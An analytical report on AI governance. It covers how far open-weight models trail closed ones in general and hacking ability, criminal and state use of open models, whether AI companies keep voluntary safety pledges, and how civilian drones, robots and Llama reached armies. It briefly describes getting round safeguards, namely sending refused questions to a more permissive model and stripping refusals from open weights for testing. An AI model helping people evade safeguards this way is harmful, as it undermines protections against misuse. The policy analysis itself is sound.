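Open models trail closed ones by much less than ten years, which limits how much safeguards on closed models can deny attackers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a public closed model had matched each major open model's score on a broad index. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla compared the length of tasks the models can complete, and AISI tested their hacking ability in July 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months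 behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined measure of hacking ability.

| What the comparison covers | Gap between open and closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model on the same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
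| Hacking, models tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, combined measure | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The gap shrinks when someone publishes a better open model and then grows daily until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The shortest figures probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident.

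Averages also hide sudden jumps in capability. In a test published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the original Kimi K3 produced none of the 41 exploits of the most severe kind, while the leading models produced about 20 on average. K3.1 Pro followed within months and was far better at hacking. A government that relied on K3's score to judge the danger from open models would soon have underestimated it.

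The time open models take to match closed ones gives a rough idea of how soon attackers could substitute one for the other. Suppose a hacking technique would be useful for 24 months before defenders made it worthless, and open models match the closed ones after five months. Safeguards on closed models could then deny attackers the technique for at most five of the 24 months, or about 21 per cent of the time. After that, anyone able to run the open model could switch to it.

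Not everyone can easily run an open model. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Many users therefore rent computers or use a company that hosts open models, and such companies can monitor customers and close accounts. Price is less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

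### Evidence of criminal and state use

Criminals began adapting open models early. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails that someone was selling on a criminal forum. The seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

State hackers have used open models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LAMEHUG, which used an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The malware sent its requests to a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face rather than carrying its own, so Hugging Face could have blocked the requests if it had recognised them.

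These cases show that attackers use open models, but not that the models made the attacks possible. A competent hacker could have written LAMEHUG's commands by hand. The cases also do not show that safeguards on closed models drove the attackers to open ones, which they may have preferred because they were cheap or easy to build into software. The covert platform for life scientists that Anthropic found is better evidence that safeguards lead people to switch models. Its developers sent a more permissive competitor the questions that Claude would refuse.

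Nobody knows how common malicious use is. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records, but a model on a private computer sends no records to its developer. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### The case for publishing

Open weights allow research that a hosted service does not. Scientists can look inside the model, alter it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Companies that keep their weights closed could give selected scientists similar access, but the scientists would need permission from the company they were studying, which could withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

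Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data or details of its own security weaknesses to anyone. Hugging Face's experience supports the argument, since the closed models it tried during the July break-in refused to help, but an open Chinese model helped.

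Openly published models also make users less dependent on a provider, which can raise the price of a hosted model, change it or withdraw it. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A foreign ministry that had built its work around one of them would have had good reason to want a model that neither the US government nor the developer could disable.

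Wider access helps people large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium published a national model with its data and training code.

These are strong arguments for publishing most models, but weaker ones for publishing the most capable models immediately. A model that recognises diseased cassava doesn't need to be able to write exploits, and the Māori broadcaster would lose little if the best hacking models stayed closed for another year. The disagreement is mostly about defenders and safety researchers, who do have reasons to want the newest weights.

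Open publication could either increase or reduce military competition. Boulanin and colleagues point out that publishing the most capable models could help armies catch up, while withholding them could make weaker states feel threatened.

### Which abilities should stay closed?

Whether publication does more harm than good depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already get. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model was better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, the model Moonshot released. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro's weights private, many attackers could have used DeepSeek's model instead, and legitimate users would have lost a good programming model. But if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes an excuse for the next. The decision matters most when a company is about to release a model with an ability that no open model yet has.

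Withholding a model now would do little to limit propaganda. Open models already write fluently in many languages, and propagandists struggle more to find an audience than to produce text.

The arguments for and against publication are more evenly balanced for hacking, because defenders can repair software if they get a head start. The date of publication should depend on how much software they have repaired and on what companies that keep their models closed are selling.

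The argument for withholding an AI capability from open release is strongest when the capability would help someone make a virus spread more easily or escape immunity. A pandemic could kill people in every country, and a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software patch. Few laboratories need this kind of help, so a developer could check each one before giving it access. Chemical weapons are also dangerous, but they do not spread from person to person, which limits the harm from a single attack.

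Even for biology, whether publication does more harm than good depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that publishing a model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic with a million deaths by 1 in 100,000. That would mean an average of ten more deaths a year, and a useful new medicine could easily save more people than that. If the chance rose by 1 in 1,000, the average would be 1,000 more deaths a year. We can't tell from current evidence which figure is closer. Since a developer can publish later but can't withdraw what it has published, this uncertainty is a reason to wait in the few cases where the possible harm is so large.

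Developers should also test the model as attackers would have it, after removing its refusals and making a serious attempt to restore any missing knowledge. Outsiders need time to run the same tests. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service for 12 days before it published the weights, and Britain's AI Security Institute released its results 34 days after publication.

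## Do companies keep their codes of conduct and voluntary pledges?

AI companies tend to keep promises that are easy to keep or good for business. Several have weakened the most demanding one, a promise to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. Moonshot can drop its rule against extending the frontier of hacking ability at any time, because it made the rule alone and nobody enforces it. Most promises in the field have the same weakness, though laws now back a few of them.

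People use "code of conduct" for several different things. Professional associations write codes of ethics for individual members, such as software engineers. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM publish principles for their own work, which they can change without anyone else's approval. In an industry pledge, several companies make the same promises, often to a government. Some codes explain how to meet duties that a law already imposes, and a company that refuses to sign one must still obey the law.

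### Does reading a code change an engineer's choice?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes the ethical decisions of software developers, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

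Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most drawn from questions programmers had asked online. One situation resembled the scandal at Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests.

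The code made no statistically significant difference for students or professionals in any of the situations. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43 per cent) were willing to write software that would evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it (38 per cent).

The groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible. In the Volkswagen case, the results are compatible with the code reducing willingness to cheat by 13 percentage points or raising it by 24. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal. A code might also give an engineer a respectable reason to refuse a manager's order, which a questionnaire can't measure.

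McNamara and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier experiment with business students, which also found no significant effect. No later team seems to have repeated the test with software engineers. But several studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, so the evidence against codes in general is weaker than this one result suggests.

Knowing about a real scandal may help more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would. The students weren't assigned to read about Volkswagen, so those who knew the story may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, engineers may find a case in which a company paid billions easier to apply than a list of principles.

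### How companies scored on the White House pledge

Individual engineers rarely decide whether their company tests its models or how well it protects them. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

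Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. A company got a point for each question where its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

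The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average scores for some of the promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
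| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with governments | 13% |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep, such as describing what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Many got full marks for labelling because they made no audio or images that needed a label, although the eight companies that did still averaged 84 per cent.

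The low score for protecting weights is the most worrying for international security, because a foreign intelligence service that stole a model could use it as freely as a published one. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. (Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but that is too high to fit with eleven zeros and a top score of two thirds.)

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of this. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But each of the measures in question had been documented by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

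The scores can also overstate a company's performance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

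The scores also do not show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signers averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the pledge's effect, someone would have to score the same companies before they signed, and preferably compare them with similar companies that never signed.

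### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Sixteen companies made a more demanding pledge in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to show how they were keeping these promises.

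Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Soon after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Later that year, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 companies had no framework.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that six of the 20 companies that signed the pledge had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. The other 12 companies, or 60 per cent, had kept the part of the pledge that was easiest to check, which was to publish a framework.

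A company can publish a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The low scores are only partly a result of the AI industry's inexperience. Other industries had decades to develop their practices, but an AI company that copied the best practice any competitor had adopted on each point would have scored 54 per cent.

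Commitments are often worded too loosely for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken them. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, so a company could briefly consider a pause, continue developing, and still keep its word. It was also unclear who had the final say.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which can differ greatly from what they do. Anthropic's framework scored highest, yet the company later disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some contractors' exchanges for 11 months. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. A review might have revealed sooner that the filters were off, but only if the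 reviewer could inspect Anthropic's systems as well as its policy documents.

### Did a pledge protect the 2024 elections?

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. They feared more fakes like the recording that circulated before Slovakia's election the previous year. They promised to develop ways of detecting deceptive AI content and tracing its origin, to respond to such content on their platforms, and to tell the public what they were doing. The accord did not require them to remove every fake and contained no penalties.

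Boulanin and colleagues partly credit such precautions for AI's limited effect on the 2024 elections, but they cite no evidence that the precautions worked. They cite only one source in that passage, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's *Don't panic (yet)* (2025), and they cite it for the other explanations.

The White House scores are a partial check on one of the Munich promises, because they cover labelling up to the end of 2024. Most of the eight companies that made audio or images had documented some way of marking them, or work on shared standards. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the marks survived when people copied and edited a file, or whether voters noticed them. A propagandist could also use an open model that adds no mark, or a service whose owner had not signed the accord.

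AI might well have had little effect even without precautions. Many voters have settled loyalties. A fake competes for attention with everything else in a campaign, and politicians could already mislead people with ordinary edited videos or false claims. Anthropic later found that most of the propaganda it disrupted attracted little genuine interest, which is consistent with this explanation.

Even a successful precaution would be hard to detect in election results. Suppose that, in an election with 10 million voters, a fake reaches 10 per cent of them and changes the votes of one in 200 of the people it reaches, or 5,000 people. If the companies' measures halve its reach, they prevent 2,500 of those changes, or 0.025 per cent of all votes. That could decide a very close race, but no opinion poll is precise enough to detect it.

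A better test would compare how far and for how long similar fakes spread on platforms that had signed the accord and platforms that had not, both before and after February 2024. Companies would have to give researchers data on the fakes they removed and how many people had already seen them. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that the precautions stopped some fakes, but not that they explain why the elections went as they did.

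### Why a company might break a promise it believes in

The companies that signed the Munich accord could all keep it without any of them falling far behind the others. A promise to delay a profitable model is harder to keep. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how competition can lead companies to take more risk than any of them would like. All three were working at OpenAI when they wrote it.

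Suppose two companies are developing similar models, and each can be careful or rush. The table gives their profits in units of $100 million, with Company A's first. The numbers are invented, but they follow the structure of the problem Askell and colleagues describe.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns $400 million by rushing and $300 million by being careful. If B rushes, A earns $100 million by rushing and nothing by being careful. Whatever B does, A therefore earns $100 million more by rushing, and the same is true for B. They both rush and earn $100 million each, although they would have earned $300 million each if both had been careful.

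More generally, let p be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will be careful. Being careful pays A more if:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

- a is A's profit if both companies are careful (3).
- b is A's profit if only A is careful (0).
- c is A's profit if only A rushes (4).
- d is A's profit if both rush (1).

With these numbers, the left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so being careful is never more profitable. A promise has no effect unless it changes one of the profits or makes a company more confident about its rival.

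Customers could change the profits if they found out which company rushed and left it for a careful rival. Suppose this lowers c from 4 to 2. The right side becomes p + 1, and being careful is more profitable whenever p is above 0.5. Each company will then be careful if it thinks the other probably will be too, so trust becomes useful. Shared standards can increase trust by settling what "careful" means, and verification can do so by letting each company see that the other has kept its word.

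Fines and liability can work without trust. In the original table, a company will stop rushing if it expects to lose more than $100 million by doing so. A $400 million fine is therefore enough only if the company thinks it has more than a one in four chance of having to pay. Better inspection raises that chance, so it can deter rushing as much as a bigger fine.

Real fines can be far too small to deter violations. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework. A company that gained $100 million by rushing would keep 99 per cent of it, even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation.

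The table may be too pessimistic in some ways. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is not always an advantage, since a company that arrives later can learn from its rival's research and mistakes. Employees also care about more than profit. And because the same companies compete repeatedly, one that keeps its word gives the others a reason to keep theirs in the future.

The usual pressures on companies are weak against security harms. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. The victims are often outsiders, like the hospitals and government bodies that an extortionist attacked with Claude Code, so they can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. Liability is also weakest against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

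Other industries have had similar problems. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation. One likely reason is that a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties, while Responsible Care has no such backing. The comparison suggests that self-regulation works better when companies know they will face penalties if it fails, though two schemes in very different industries can't prove this.

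### Which promises gave way

Competition can be expected to weaken promises that could let a rival get ahead, and several have weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached danger thresholds. In terms of the payoff table, a company that makes its precautions depend on its rivals thinks p is too low and does not want to be the only careful one.

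In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. They also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

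The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the seven experts who graded the companies share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is a reason for caution about the grades, which ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's views matter less for the finding about pauses, because readers can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

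Competition may not be the only reason companies break their promises, since some early promises were probably unrealistic. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's honesty about what the company could not do alone. Counting broken promises also penalises companies that made ambitious ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published full safety frameworks by June 2026, 16 months after the Seoul deadline. They therefore had no detailed commitments to weaken. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises open models, and that users of these models can add the safety controls they need.

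Companies have also become more careful in some respects. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover the use of models inside the company, and Meta explained in more detail how it identifies risks. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, although almost none were interested at first. These changes improve transparency, but they require much less of a company than stopping work on a product.

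The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view is that OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Both pauses came soon after alarming experiences with its own models, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Such an accident gives a company more reason to slow down, because it can see that rushing might damage its own systems and reputation. The pauses were too short to show that a company would give up its lead for a year, but they do show that a company will sometimes accept a short delay alone when it expects to be harmed itself.

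In theory, a promise could end the race. In 2018 OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level general AI first. If every leading company made such a promise and believed the others' promises, rushing would bring much less advantage. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival's values were good enough, and it would have to do so when it had the most to lose by giving up.

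### Rules with and without a law behind them

Governments have tried to solve the problem by getting companies to accept the same rules. The table compares four recent attempts.

| Text | Who takes part | Main duties | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Any developer of advanced AI | 11 recommended actions, from managing risks to labelling content | Companies report on themselves | None |
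| EU code of practice (2025) | Companies that choose to sign | A safety framework that meets set criteria | The EU's AI Office | None for leaving the code, but fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies have agreed to its first deadlines | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | Auditors hired by the companies | None, as it is voluntary |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | No common system | None, as it is voluntary |

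The G7 code covers the whole life of an AI system. Developers should look for risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, report incidents, and guard against thieves and disloyal staff. The code is a useful checklist, but Boulanin and colleagues complain that both the G7 and EU texts give little concrete guidance on which risks to put first or how to test for them. Two companies could therefore follow the same recommendation in very different ways without either being clearly wrong.

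The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and signing the EU code is a way to demonstrate compliance, as Stelling and colleagues explain. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but still has these duties. Boulanin and colleagues write that the code is voluntary and that companies face no financial sanctions for failing to comply, which is true of the code itself but misleading about the companies' legal position.

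The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. In the two-company example, a fine of that size would outweigh the gain from rushing if the company thought there was more than a one in six chance of having to pay it.

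Whether companies see the risk that way will depend on how the Commission uses its new power. The Commission has to show that a company broke a duty, which is difficult when specialists disagree about how to test for a danger. Companies also lobbied against stricter legal requirements while the EU drafted its rules, and they may challenge a large fine in court.

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This promise is much easier to check than most of those the White House obtained in 2023, because it has a fixed date and a specific task.

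The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client. Accountants who audit companies face the same conflict of interest, but they are subject to laws and professional regulators. The standards could reduce the problem by requiring auditors to publish their main findings and giving them access to a company's systems as well as its policies.

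More countries back the Paris Call, but it imposes fewer firm duties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories on 9 November included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and a company can avoid outside testing by deciding that the testing is not "appropriate". Prompt alerts about serious incidents could still keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack.

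The missing signatures matter because a company is more likely to be careful if it expects its closest competitors to be careful too. OpenAI learns little about Google's intentions from a text that Google has not signed. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is among the six companies that accepted the White House deadlines. The AI Act covers Chinese and American developers that offer their models in Europe, whether or not they sign anything, but it can't make them follow the same rules elsewhere.

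## Can developers keep civilian AI out of weapons and wars?

Developers have had little success keeping civilian products out of wars once soldiers found them useful. They have more influence over products they run on their own servers or that customers rely on them to improve. But an army can often find another supplier, and in 2026 the US Defense Department shut a leading AI company out of its work after the company insisted on limits.

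### What a developer can control

The simplest tool for restricting military use is a usage policy, a set of rules that every customer accepts. A contract can add terms for a particular customer. Neither prevents misuse by itself, because the developer cannot act on a violation until it learns of it. Developers can also ask buyers who they are and what they plan to do, and refuse to sell to some of them. Export-control law makes some of this screening compulsory. A company may need a government licence to sell certain goods or software abroad, and it must not sell to buyers on some official blacklists.

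Makers of drones and robots can also build limits into the product. Geofencing uses satellite positioning to keep a drone from flying in listed areas, and a robot could carry sensors that detect an attached weapon and shut the robot down.

Resale weakens most of these measures. A camera drone may go from the factory to a distributor, a shop and a volunteer who gives it to a brigade, and each seller can truthfully say that its customer was a civilian. Many firms in the chain may not ask about the customer at all. The small and medium-sized companies that Boulanin and colleagues consulted commonly said that dual use was rarely a top priority.

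### DJI's drones in Ukraine

Within two months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies were widely using DJI's camera drones, mainly for reconnaissance, according to DroneDJ's *DJI condemns use of its drones in the Russia-Ukraine war* (2022). DJI already had a policy of not marketing or selling its products for military use, and it gave no after-sales service for drones it knew to be in military hands, as Defense Mirror's *Chinese Drone Maker DJI Stops Exports to Russia, Ukraine* (2022) reports. Its dealers had agreed not to supply customers who clearly planned to use the drones in combat, and DJI could drop any dealer who broke that agreement.

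In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, accused Russian forces of using DJI products to navigate missiles and kill civilians. Euronews (2022) reported that DJI rejected the claim but admitted it knew of footage that appeared to show the Russian military flying its drones. Fedorov asked DJI to block drones in Ukraine that came from other countries, including any activated in Russia or Syria. DJI offered to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally asked, but warned that this would affect every DJI drone there. Ukrainian soldiers also relied on DJI drones. Blocking only drones bought abroad would still have cut off some of Ukraine's supply, since foreign volunteers were donating them.

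In late April DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. In *Dji halt drone shipments russia ukraine war*, DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg acknowledged that drones had reached the war despite the rules for dealers, that the halt was not foolproof, and that it might penalise people who flew drones for harmless reasons. He thought the company had to do something anyway.

DJI therefore changed its behaviour at some cost to itself, but there is little sign that it denied either army a capability. Soldiers and volunteers could buy the drones in other countries, and some users modified the software to remove built-in limits. The suspension may have raised prices or caused delays. Measuring that would require comparing prices and deliveries before and after April 2022, and separating the effect of DJI's decision from the effect of soaring demand.

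Ukraine also learned to make replacements. In *Mavic vs Slavic* (Stanovych, 2026), the manufacturer Vyriy Industries presents its Slavic reconnaissance drone as a Ukrainian alternative to Chinese commercial quadcopters such as DJI's Mavic. Fulco reports in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022. It has since cut this dependence drastically, but some essential parts are still hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost. Ukraine had many reasons to build its own drones, so DJI's suspension can't fully explain the shift.

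A government, unlike DJI, can restrict parts from every manufacturer at once. On 18 November 2026 China introduced new export restrictions on jet engines, autopilots, radio modules and other components. Militarnyi's *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components* (2026) describes these components as parts used in Russian strike drones. It is too early to know whether fewer of them will reach Russia. The restrictions could also hurt Ukraine, which still buys Chinese parts. A government that controls such a supply can use it to favour one side.

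General-purpose computers are even harder to keep out of weapons than complete drones. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer for robots and smart cameras, killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022. DroneXL reports that the drone selected its own target. Investigators can identify the chip from the wreckage, but proving what the software did in the last seconds of a flight is harder.

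### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their own robots or help others to do so, to review customers' plans where possible, and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk. They also called for regulation. The letter did not object to the weapons that governments already use to defend themselves.

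Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) cite it as a company that already enforces such terms to some extent, through measures like withdrawing access or refusing software updates. But the letter set up no inspections, so outsiders rely mostly on company disclosures and photographs.

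In May 2024, Chinese state television broadcast footage of a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. The robot resembled a model made by the Chinese company Unitree, which denied selling to the Chinese military. The robot could be Unitree's even if the denial is true, because an army can buy a robot from a dealer and attach the rifle itself. In that case, Unitree would have kept its promise not to arm robots, but the promise would not have prevented the army from arming one.

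Armies can also buy from companies that never signed the pledge, such as Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells similar robots to armed forces. A year before the pledge, a weapons company displayed a rifle mounted on a Ghost Robotics robot at an army trade show in Washington. The pledge may still have value if it makes armed robots less respectable or discourages police forces and private buyers, who have fewer willing suppliers than armies do.

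Weapon detection would in theory protect against a robot being armed after resale, because the software would stay on the robot. It could detect the recoil of a shot or use the robot's cameras to recognise a gun. However, an owner could cover a camera or replace the software, so detection is more likely to stop a careless customer than an army with its own engineers. A detector could also mistake a drill for a gun and stop a rescue robot in a collapsed building.

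### How published control software reaches armies

Open Robotics signed the letter, but anyone can download its best-known software, the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of open tools for programming robots. Righetti and Boulanin point out that ROS now also supports military robots through a version called ROS-M. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, open software that stabilises and steers small multi-rotor drones, to build drones that explode on impact. ISIS combined commercial drones with open ground-control software and found ways around no-fly zones.

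These cases differ morally, since Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion. Righetti and Boulanin worry that robotics lacks some of the obstacles that slow the development of other weapons. Few groups can make a nuclear or biological weapon, but any motivated person can assemble a crude armed drone from shop-bought parts and free code.

Righetti and Boulanin want researchers to keep publishing, but suggest scoring each project from 1 to 3 for the likelihood of misuse and from 1 to 3 for its severity, then multiplying the scores. A theoretical paper on surgical robots would score low, because turning it into a weapon would take a lot of work. Mature software for flying drones would score much higher. The scores are subjective, so Righetti and Boulanin recommend involving people with different views, including those whom misuse could affect.

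They make four broad recommendations:

- Universities should teach dual-use risks within core robotics courses.
- Funders, journals and conferences should ask for risk assessments and reward good ones, for instance with prizes.
- The field should screen high-risk papers before publication and restrict access to some code and data. People who want access would have to prove their identity and state their purpose, as customers of gene synthesis companies often do.
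- Roboticists should agree on uses they consider unacceptable and write them into licences, so that they can withdraw access from people who break the terms or sue them.

The comparison with gene synthesis is a weaker argument for restricting access to software than it seems. A gene synthesis company can refuse to ship an order, but one approved user can leak a program to everyone. Restricting Betaflight now would achieve almost nothing, because nobody can recall the copies that drone makers already have. Restrictions would work better for new software that is almost ready to use in a weapon, such as a package for controlling swarms.

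A licence that bans use in weapons would not count as open source under the usual definition, which requires software to be free to use for any purpose. A university or a listed company might obey such a licence, but an army at war probably would not.

One of their smaller proposals, a systematic record of real cases of misuse, would be cheap and useful. It would list the technology involved in each case, where it was misused and for what purpose. Without such a record, researchers are mostly guessing which of their publications matter to armed forces.

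### Two armies and one language model

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and both American and Chinese military users have reportedly worked with them. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot on Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, and Meta called this use unauthorised. Days later Meta made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors, and the company Scale AI introduced a version called Defense Llama.

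The ban on military use therefore probably restrained American contractors, whom Meta could sue, more than it restrained the Chinese army. Meta removed this imbalance with its exception, but also gave up the general principle against military use.

Neither case shows that Llama gave an army an important advantage. Righetti and Boulanin cite a report in The Intercept that Defense Llama's own advertising contained "worthless" advice on airstrikes. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so this is poor evidence about what an army could do with an open model today.

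### Companies that dropped their limits

Like Meta, Google and OpenAI have relaxed their limits on military uses of AI. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, which left room for work such as cyber defence, but it kept a ban on developing weapons.

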